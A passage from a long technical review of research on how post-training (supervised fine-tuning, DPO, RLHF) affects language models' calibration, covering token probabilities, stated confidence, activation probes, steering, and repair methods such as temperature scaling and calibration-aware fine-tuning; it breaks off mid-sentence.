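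A temperature correction can lower the ECE without restoring the base model's probabilities on individual questions, because it only has to bring average confidence down to the level of accuracy. Anthropic's success with a temperature of 2.5 is therefore weak evidence that RLHF had merely sharpened the base model's probabilities. The same temperature worked on three tests, which is somewhat better evidence, because a mixture of unrelated distortions would probably have needed a different temperature on each.

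The correction can be much less effective outside exams. When *SupportCal* applied the method to models classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the corrected ECE of six models still ranged from about 0.11 to 0.20. The method uses the base model as its guide instead of correct labels, so a poorly calibrated base model could cause some of that error. Fitting a temperature with the correct labels would show how much of the error no single temperature can remove.

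## Tests of confidence stated in words

Chatbot users read a model's words and rarely see its token probabilities. OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 and Anthropic's 2022 experiment covered only the probabilities, so they don't show whether post-training also distorts the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is. If a post-trained model can still state its confidence accurately, the calibration loss matters less to users, and the model must still contain information about its uncertainty.

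### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a base model, to follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%". The training set had about 10,000 questions involving addition or subtraction. Each answer's confidence label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, whether or not the particular answer was right. In one training example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to the nearest hundred, but the label is 19% because it usually failed at such questions.

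Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two kinds of arithmetic that were not in the training set. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for the original model's token probabilities. On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, with a gap of 9 points compared with 19 for stated confidence. Token probabilities did worse on the questions with several right answers because a model that could name any of dozens of primes gives each one a small probability, even if it is almost certain to name a correct one. Stated confidence can instead describe how likely the answer is to be right.

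GPT-3 seems to have drawn on information from pre-training. Fifty examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on thousands. A separate predictor that used only obvious signs of difficulty, such as the number of digits and the operation, did worse than the model's stated confidence. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better as confidence labels than words from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3 apparently got no help from the words' ordinary meaning and had to learn which label went with which kind of answer.

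### Stated and sampled confidence in five assistants

Tian and colleagues tested whether models trained with RLHF could state their confidence without being trained to do so. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They wrote short answers to 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and a GPT model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

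In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. In other prompts, they asked for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and took the guess with the highest probability as the answer. Because many providers did not expose token probabilities, the researchers compared the stated probabilities with sampled confidence, the agreement among ten replies. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4.

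| Question set | Sampled, 10 replies | Stated, one guess | Stated, two guesses | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |

GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampled confidence on every question set. With a single guess, the advantage on SciQ was small, and on TruthfulQA even four guesses left a large error. Asking for more guesses seems mainly to have lowered the stated confidences. On SciQ, four guesses cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by almost three-quarters, but the new confidences were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, as the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered fell from 0.843 to 0.815.

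The other models were less consistent. Claude 1's stated confidence had a higher ECE than its sampled confidence on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216) and TruthfulQA (0.440 against 0.432), as did Claude 2's on SciQ (0.204 against 0.181). Small changes to the request also affected ECE. On SciQ, ChatGPT's was 0.234 when it gave its answer and probability together, and 0.340 when it gave the probability in a second turn.

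In another version, models expressed their confidence by choosing a phrase, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". When Tian and colleagues converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people, GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.241. When they instead gave each phrase a probability equal to GPT-4's accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase, the ECE fell to 0.082. Much of the error probably came from GPT-4 choosing phrases that expressed more confidence than its accuracy justified.

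Ten replies give only a rough estimate of a model's probability for an answer. A model that gives an answer 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving it in all ten replies, which makes its sampled confidence 100%. Adjusting the temperature can't correct that figure, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. For the Claude models, the default settings also discarded unlikely tokens before sampling, which makes replies agree more often. The experiment therefore shows that asking GPT-4 for its confidence works better than sampling ten replies, but not that it works better than reading the token probabilities.

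Llama 2 had a public base version, so Tian and colleagues could also compare a model before and after RLHF. In the 70-billion-parameter model, RLHF generally made the token probabilities worse calibrated, in line with OpenAI's result for GPT-4. The chat model's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average than its sampled confidence was, with a lower ECE on all three sets (0.071 against 0.151 on TriviaQA, for example). But stated confidence was less useful for identifying errors on TriviaQA, where the area under the accuracy curve was 0.793, against 0.865 for sampled confidence. Tian and colleagues did not report the base model's stated confidence, so their comparison doesn't show whether RLHF changed it.

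### Why a second study found stated confidence too high

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion at about the same time in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B to answer eight sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, law, ethics and dates, and to state their confidence in each answer. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.627.

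The two papers' measurements for GPT-4 barely conflict. Xiong and colleagues found an ECE between 0.085 and 0.310 on the eight sets, and Tian and colleagues' figures for a single guess ran from 0.024 to 0.350. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, but the two scales are probably similar. In one of their results for Claude 1, the ECE (0.358) is larger than the Brier score of the same confidences (0.340), which would be impossible if the gaps were squared and averaged. The papers differ more in what they compare, since Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better than sampled confidence, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was good enough to rely on.

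The choice of task explains much of the remaining variation in results. When GPT-3.5 answered word problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, without working through them, it got 28% right and had an ECE of 0.66, which implies an average stated confidence of about 94%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 80% and the ECE fell to 0.10, but the stated confidence hardly changed. If a model gives a confidence of 90% for almost every question, its ECE mostly measures how hard the questions are. Such a model will look well calibrated on a trivia quiz if it gets most of the answers right.

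Reasoning also makes sampling more useful. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason through each question five times and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence. On GSM8K this gave an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.548 when the model stated its confidence once. Agreement also had the lower ECE averaged over five datasets (0.187 against 0.250), whereas Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence had the lower ECE on most factual questions. The results probably differ because calculation mistakes tend to produce a different answer each time, while a model with a false factual belief can repeat it in every reply.

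Prompts account for less of the disagreement, and a prompt that improves calibration can reduce accuracy. Asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had done, gave an average ECE of 0.178, better than the 0.250 with step-by-step reasoning. But that prompt didn't let the model write out its working, and accuracy on GSM8K was 23% instead of 80%, a drop few users would accept for better calibration.

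The choice of metric can hide the problem. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the GSM8K questions correctly and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, even though its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### The same request before and after post-training

Neither *Just Ask for Calibration* nor Xiong and colleagues' paper compared the confidence a base model states with the confidence its post-trained version states, which is the most important comparison here. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* makes that comparison for six open models. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, and asked the model how confident it was in that answer, as a percentage.

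| Model | ECE of stated percentage, base | ECE of stated percentage, post-trained | Extra confidence when the answer appears as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.513 | 8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 | 0.414 | 2 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 | 0.654 | 20 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 | 0.676 | 35 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 | 0.713 | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 | 0.677 | 32 points |

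Stated confidence was less well calibrated after post-training in all six models. It was still worse when the researchers prompted the post-trained models in the plain format they used for the base models, so the chat format can't be the whole cause. These results are strong evidence that the damage extends to stated confidence, though most of the base models were already bad at stating their confidence.

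The errors are much larger than in earlier studies partly because of the design. Only one option in four is right, but a model's four stated figures don't have to add up to 100%. If they add up to 300%, the model's average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 25%, so its ECE is at least 0.50. Letter probabilities can't produce this error because they add up to about 100%. The study is therefore good evidence about how post-training affects stated confidence, but poor evidence about whether stated confidence is worse than token probabilities.

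The last column of the table comes from a second experiment on the post-trained models. The researchers placed an identical answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. Models stated 18 percentage points more confidence on average when the answer appeared to be their own. With phrases instead of percentages, the difference was 27 points. It was 16.5 points when the questions had no listed options, and 11 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Because the question and answer are the same in both versions, the extra confidence can't reflect better evidence that the answer is right. The researchers recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be correct, which lowered the ECE in every model tested.

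### Accuracy signals inside the model

Other researchers have looked for uncertainty in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from the activations whether an answer will be right. They can also steer the model by adding chosen numbers to its activations while it writes, and see whether its stated confidence changes.

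Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both methods on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured each model's accuracy on each question by having it answer 50 times. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output correlated with this accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without solving the problem.

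Each probe is a direction in activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For the accuracy and confidence directions, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so these two were about as related as two chosen by chance. Miao and Ungar found much the same when they compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle was between 76 and 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets.

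Orthogonal directions don't prove that the two signals are independent. If $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the probes' outputs have covariance $w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c$, which can be well above zero even when $w_a^{\top}w_c = 0$ because components of the activations tend to vary together. The accuracy probe may also have picked up how hard a type of question usually is, which need not involve the model judging its own answer. The result does show that the activations contained information about accuracy that the model's stated confidence poorly reflected.

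Miao and Ungar built a two-stage correction to make a model's stated confidence match its internal signal. A probe first estimates from the activations how likely the model is to solve a problem. The researchers then look up how much steering makes the model state that figure, and apply it. They describe the resulting calibration as 4 to 7 times better. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the published expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen, or by factors of about 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4. Because the steering makes the model repeat the probe's estimate, the gain is evidence that the probe is good and the output can be controlled, but the model has not learned to consult its own signal.

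Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence to specific parts of two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They replaced the models' wrong answers with the right ones and focused on cases where this made the model less confident. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the difference in confidence. Steering ten of these components cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama.

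The improvement for Llama is less impressive than it looks. Slightly weaker steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The steering that improved ECE most therefore probably made the model's stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues found these components in post-trained models, and their experiments don't establish whether post-training created them.

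*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between what a model computes and what it states in a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. On TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The model appears to assess its answer as soon as it finishes writing, before any request for a rating, and to retrieve that assessment later. When the researchers copied the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

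Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at that line break explained 38%. Stated confidence is therefore more than a rough copy of the token probabilities, which may be why it sometimes does better than they do. Kumaran and colleagues had the model rate an answer already in its context, whereas Miao and Ungar's smaller models rated their chances of solving a problem before attempting it. Model size or the timing of the request could explain why one study found a useful connection and the other found almost none.

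### Lost information or poor expression

Probes still work on post-trained models, which is evidence that post-training does not destroy information about uncertainty. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. Probes of its activations were much better calibrated than the confidence it stated, and the same held for two models from the Chinese GLM family. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that their stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Probes on the same questions reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

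Retraining also suggests that the fault lies in how models express confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence, which cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed almost level. Models also state more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own, which fits a fault of expression because the facts are the same whoever gives the answer.

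The evidence that RLHF removes information is weaker. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, RLHF generally raised Llama-2-70B's ECE and lowered the area under its accuracy curve. Simply rescaling the model's confidence would not have changed that area. But the area also falls if the model gets more questions wrong, and it is based on token probabilities, so the missing information could still be in the activations. An AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 is also well below the perfect score of 1, but this may be because some information was lost or because the base models never had more.

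Researchers could directly test how much of the accuracy signal survives post-training by fitting the same accuracy probe to a base model and its post-trained version, then comparing the AUROCs on the same questions. Miao and Ungar ran a similar test, using steering directions from base models to raise and lower the confidence that the post-trained versions stated. This worked in all three model families, so the mechanism that sets stated confidence had at least partly survived. This result does not show how much of the accuracy signal survived.

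Present evidence suggests that post-training mainly damages how models express uncertainty, and that much of the underlying information remains. But the base models tested already expressed uncertainty poorly. Miao and Ungar measured a mismatch between accuracy and stated confidence in a base model, and the six base models asked about MMLU answers stated their confidence badly before post-training made it worse.

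## Tests on open models: which training stage does the damage

Some developers publish the weights of both the base and post-trained versions of their models, and a few also publish the versions in between. Outside researchers can use these to repeat OpenAI's comparison and find the training stage at which calibration gets worse.

The developers of many open models use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of RLHF in the strict sense. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

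### How much of the loss comes from the chat format

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* includes the closest open-model counterpart to OpenAI's plots. Besides asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once in the chat format.

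| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, ECE rose by 0.131 with the prompt unchanged and by another 0.027 in the chat format, so training caused about five-sixths of the calibration loss. Accuracy went up in all six models, so lower accuracy can't explain the loss. The larger model in each family lost less calibration.

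The format seems to matter more when a model writes its answer out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models in *The Alignment Paradox*, and measured confidence as the geometric average probability of the answer's tokens. The post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of 95% or more as their base models did. This is partly because they were this confident far more often, whether right or wrong, but their confidence was also less reliable. Of the answers at 95% or above, 3% to 4% were wrong before post-training and 11% to 26% afterwards.

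In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B made 18 of these confident errors before post-training. After post-training, it made 637 in the chat format but only 108 with the base model's prompt. The chat format therefore accounts for about 85% of the increase in Llama, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and half in Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but their counts don't support this.

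### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute the calibration loss to supervised fine-tuning. They trained Meta's LLaMA-7B for three passes over one of two sets of instructions and replies: Alpaca, which came from an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, which came from volunteers. They then applied PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, to a model trained on Alpaca, using answers ranked by GPT-4 instead of people. They measured calibration on MMLU, on ordinary text and on names in Wikipedia sentences.

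Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse on all three, and more so with each pass. Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant. PPO afterwards made no significant difference, even after three passes.

Supervised fine-tuning harms calibration even though it scores predictions in the same way as pre-training. A fine-tuning set typically has one reply per instruction, and a model that sees the same reply several times can lower its loss by giving that reply nearly all the probability. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety in the training data makes this worse. Alpaca was generated from only 175 hand-written tasks, and its replies resemble one another more than OpenAssistant's do.

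Their finding about PPO is less certain because they ran it with LoRA to save computing power. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In their supervised experiments, it almost stopped calibration from getting worse with further passes over the training data. PPO may have looked harmless because LoRA limited how much it could change the model.

Models from other groups show a different pattern. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023), He, Cui and colleagues followed two of them through their training stages. In AlpacaFarm, another descendant of LLaMA-7B, confidence on MMLU rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during PPO. In Zephyr, which started from Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning left confidence and calibration intact, but DPO then raised confidence sharply.

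The clearest figures come from Luo, Wang and colleagues, who tested three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on the medical questions of MedMCQA. Before temperature correction, its ECE was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They don't give a figure for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the closely related base Llama-3-8B scored 0.095. If the two base models are similarly calibrated, supervised fine-tuning added about 0.05, DPO about 0.10 and the final stage nothing measurable.

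Huang and colleagues traced a Llama-3.1-8B model through the same sequence of stages. They report that supervised fine-tuning made the probabilities at the start of an answer less spread out, and that preference training then widened the gap between the most likely token and the alternatives. They probably used the same Tülu versions, so their results add more detail than independent confirmation.

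### Uncertainty about the answer and about its format

He and colleagues also offer an explanation of what goes wrong. A model that faces a multiple-choice question is uncertain about which option is right, and separately about how to begin its reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the two:

$$p(\text{reply}) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{format}) \times p(\text{format}).$$

Suppose a base model is given a multiple-choice question with no solved examples. There is a 30% chance that it starts its reply with an option, such as "(A)", and a 70% chance that it starts with something else, such as "Let's think step by step". When it starts with an option, it picks A 60% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. The probability that its reply starts with "(A)" is then 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. If options it picks 60% of the time are right 60% of the time, its choice among the options is perfectly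 calibrated, but the 18% figure makes it look badly underconfident.

Five solved questions in the prompt show the model which format to use. The probability that it names an option rises to nearly 1, and the probability of "(A)" rises to about 0.60. Post-training also teaches the format, and if it did nothing else, the model would be well calibrated. But if it also raised the model's preference for A from 0.60 to 0.90, confidence would exceed accuracy by 30 points. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four letters would have corrected the 0.18, since 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60, but it would not correct the 0.90.

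He and colleagues argue that ordinary post-training confuses the two kinds of uncertainty because it rewards correct answers and well-liked formats at the same time. To test this, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the trivial task of picking the option that matched a given word, and controlled what the training could change. In one version of DPO, both answers in a pair named the same option, and the preferred one was "(A)" rather than "It's (A)". In another, the two answers had the same format but named different options.

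Training on format alone left the model's confidence and ECE on MMLU close to those of the base model given solved examples. Training on which option to choose made it overconfident, most severely with DPO. The model learned to answer the word task correctly every time, up from 70%, so near-certainty was justified there, but it carried over to MMLU questions, where it was not justified. This is good evidence that post-training can damage calibration on subjects it doesn't cover.

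Using the result to fix the problem is harder. In a real conversation, the preferred reply usually differs from the rejected one in both content and form, and He and colleagues say they don't know how to separate the two in open-ended answers.

### Why some tests show an improvement

Oh and Hwang compared models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on five sets of multiple-choice questions, and found that some models' ECE fell after post-training. They varied the error score and how they measured confidence. For confidence, they added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an option, used only its least likely token, or took the probability of the option's letter.

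The first two methods had mixed results. With the least likely token, Mistral-7B's calibration error fell by about 6% on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, even when measured with a score that counts every option. When Oh and Hwang combined that score with letter probabilities, calibration got worse for every model on every task. They call these conditions stricter because options often share most of their wording ("2.2x10^11 kg" and "2.2x10^14 kg", for example) and letters remove the overlap.

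Oh and Hwang settled on this combination partly after seeing which results were consistent, so "always harmful under strict conditions" is a weaker finding than it sounds. But letter probabilities are a sensible choice for other reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both used them. The order of the models was also stable across tasks, with OLMo-7B always having the largest relative increase and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang infer that each developer's training data and methods matter more than the test.

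The distinction between answer and format may explain some of the exceptions. Oh and Hwang gave the models no solved examples, and He and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on some tasks in that setting. A post-trained model can then have the lower ECE only because the base model is poorly calibrated without examples. Two of Oh and Hwang's exceptions occurred on HellaSwag, where He and colleagues found that the post-trained models lost this apparent advantage once the prompt included examples.

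### Repairing calibration with more fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe poor calibration as universal among models trained on preferences. They attribute it to "preference collapse", in which training can push a model to prefer an answer nearly always, even if only 70% of people prefer it. They say this tendency carries over to the options in exam questions. Their tests can't show that the problem is universal, because they chose four models with notably poor calibration. They left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent.

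Their repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is supervised training on exam questions with known answers. They trained the models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and the science test OpenBookQA, and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sources. The ECE of the chosen answer fell from between 0.1422 and 0.2010 to between 0.0239 and 0.0651. But when ECE was measured over all the options, fitting a single temperature gave a lower error than this fine-tuning in every model.

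| Model | Chosen answer: before | Chosen answer: temperature | Chosen answer: fine-tuning | All options: temperature | All options: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.071 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy slightly, which adjusting the temperature can't do. The models did about as well as before in comparisons of their general answers.

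Xiao and colleagues explain when such a repair should work by imagining the most accurate model that is also perfectly calibrated. Call its accuracy $a^*$. A model with a lower accuracy $a$ is in the "calibratable" regime, where it could reach an ECE of zero without getting more answers wrong. For a reasonably trained model in this regime, they give the range

$$0 \le \text{ECE} \le 2\,(a^* - a).$$

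If $a^*$ is 60%, a model that gets 50% right should have an ECE of at most 0.20. A model more accurate than $a^*$ is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error must remain because $a^*$ is the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the second regime with heavier fine-tuning, in which the model also learns to predict the text of the questions. Tülu's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 despite a training penalty for miscalibration. They think this trade-off between accuracy and calibration is unavoidable.

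That conclusion is doubtful. A model that is right 83% of the time could assign 83% confidence to every answer and have an ECE of zero for its chosen answers without changing any of them. If there is a threshold, it must come from the limits of the network or the training method, and Xiao and colleagues leave its value open. Most of the accuracy gain also did not carry over to a different science test, where it was less than two points.

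Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue more generally in *Know When You're Wrong* that supervised training favours calibration because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a related algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question) instead keep adding probability to any answer with a slight advantage in reward. DPO depends only on how much more likely the preferred answer has become than the rejected one, so it doesn't tie the probabilities to accuracy.

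They tested this by training the post-trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways, with the same data from seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training clearly repaired calibration, but the experiment doesn't show that GRPO or DPO causes damage, since both lowered the ECE. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. That is plausible, but the model had already been through GRPO, so any damage may have happened before the experiment began. A proper test for damage would start from the base model.

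These repairs seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration. The most likely explanation is that the training data differed. Zhu and colleagues trained on chat replies and tested on exams, while the repairs used training questions of the same kind as the test. Xie, Liu and Yao also trained the model to judge whether an answer was right.

### Borrowing confidence from a base model

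Luo, Wang and colleagues fit a temperature without an answer key, using a method they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). In earlier work, He and colleagues matched Llama-2-Chat 70B to its base model with five examples per task, and the best temperature ranged from 1.25 to 3.62 across tasks. DACA adds a filter that keeps only questions on which the two models choose the same option.

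Suppose a base model gives four options 50%, 20%, 15% and 15%, and the post-trained model gives them 4%, 90%, 3% and 3%. The base model's 50% is its confidence in the first option, not a measure of how often the post-trained model is right to choose the second. Matching the two sets of probabilities would also mean lowering the second option from 90% to 20%. No temperature can lower the top choice of four below 25%, and here the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes all four options equally likely. Many questions like this would leave the corrected model's confidence far too low.

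Luo, Wang and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's top answer a probability below 25%. This claim is too strong, because a finite temperature can fit much better if the post-trained model gives 50% to its own top answer and 40% to the base model's. The practical point still holds, because disagreements between the two models tend to push the temperature up.

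When the two models agree, the base model's confidence refers to the same answer, so it is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the post-trained model is right. It may be a little low, since an answer both models choose is more likely to be correct than one only the base model chooses.

DACA cut GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.23% to 6.99% with Gemma-3-12B as the base model. With two smaller, worse-calibrated base models, it cut the ECE to about 8%, so the choice of base model matters less than one might expect.

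### RLHF or post-training

The studies that separate the stages disagree about how much harm each one does.

| Study | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Calibration worsens | PPO: little change |
| He and colleagues | LLaMA-7B (AlpacaFarm) | Confidence rises | PPO: rises further |
| He and colleagues | Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | Calibration holds | DPO: confidence rises sharply |
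| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | ECE 0.149 | DPO: 0.251; checkable answers: 0.252 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone can damage calibration. Vicuna is further evidence of this. Xiao and colleagues list it as an RLHF model, but its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and its ECE was 0.142. In three of the four rows, however, preference training made the model more confident than it was after supervised fine-tuning. The exception is the experiment that used LoRA for PPO.

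"Calibration loss from post-training" is therefore a safer name than "calibration loss from RLHF", which fits only some of the evidence. Most of the recent open models used DPO, and only two small models in the table went through PPO, with opposite results. But readers may take the broader name to mean that any further training does harm, when supervised training on suitable questions can reverse the loss.

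Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, make it even harder to blame a single training stage. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), the effect of each kind of training depended on when researchers measured confidence. Models trained with reinforcement learning were poorly calibrated before they began to reason. Supervised fine-tuning kept confidence informative during the reasoning but made it less useful for choosing among finished attempts.

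The open-model results make OpenAI's finding about GPT-4 easier to believe, because independent groups found the same change in models with different data and training methods. The size of GPT-4's change also looks ordinary. Its ECE rose by 0.067 on its MMLU questions, compared with 0.052 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open model in the comparable test. This comparison is rough because the methods differed.

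The tests on open models can't establish which training stage harmed GPT-4's calibration. The models tested stage by stage had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none was trained with GPT-4's combination of human rankings and rubric-based rewards. The tests do show that supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both could produce a before-and-after plot like OpenAI's. DACA's success with GPT-4o doesn't narrow this down, because Gemma is only a stand-in for GPT-4o's unpublished base model, and the difference between Gemma and GPT-4o doesn't measure what OpenAI's training changed.

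## How rewards teach overconfidence, and training that corrects it

The tests on open models show that preference training usually makes a model more confident, but they don't show why. Researchers have found two likely causes. Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and tests that mark each answer right or wrong give no credit for saying "I don't know".

### Reward models prefer high stated confidence

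*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favor stated confidence regardless of a response's quality. The researchers took responses from RewardBench, a test set that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a confidence score between 7 and 10, the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was the better or the worse one. When the better response carried the low score and the worse one the high score, the models gave a higher reward to the worse response much more often than before the scores were added.

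Leng and colleagues tested what this bias does in training by running PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, on supervised versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They report that ordinary PPO worsened the calibration of stated confidence, but for Llama3-8B, calibration improved in 9 of 12 comparisons, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE), probably because accuracy rose in most of them. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose on five of six question sets when the model answered without reasoning, by at most 0.017.

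Ordinary PPO is a poor test of the bias because its training prompts didn't include a request for a confidence score. In another run, the researchers added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the biased reward model. Llama3-8B then got 77.5% of the questions right on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with an ECE of 0.222. If a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average stated confidence, here 99.7%. The same sum is 92.6% for the supervised model and 93.7% after ordinary PPO. Stated confidence therefore rose almost to 100% when the reward model scored it, which is good evidence that the bias can cause overconfidence.

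Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO begins. The researchers fine-tune it on copies of better and worse responses with high and low confidence scores, using the loss

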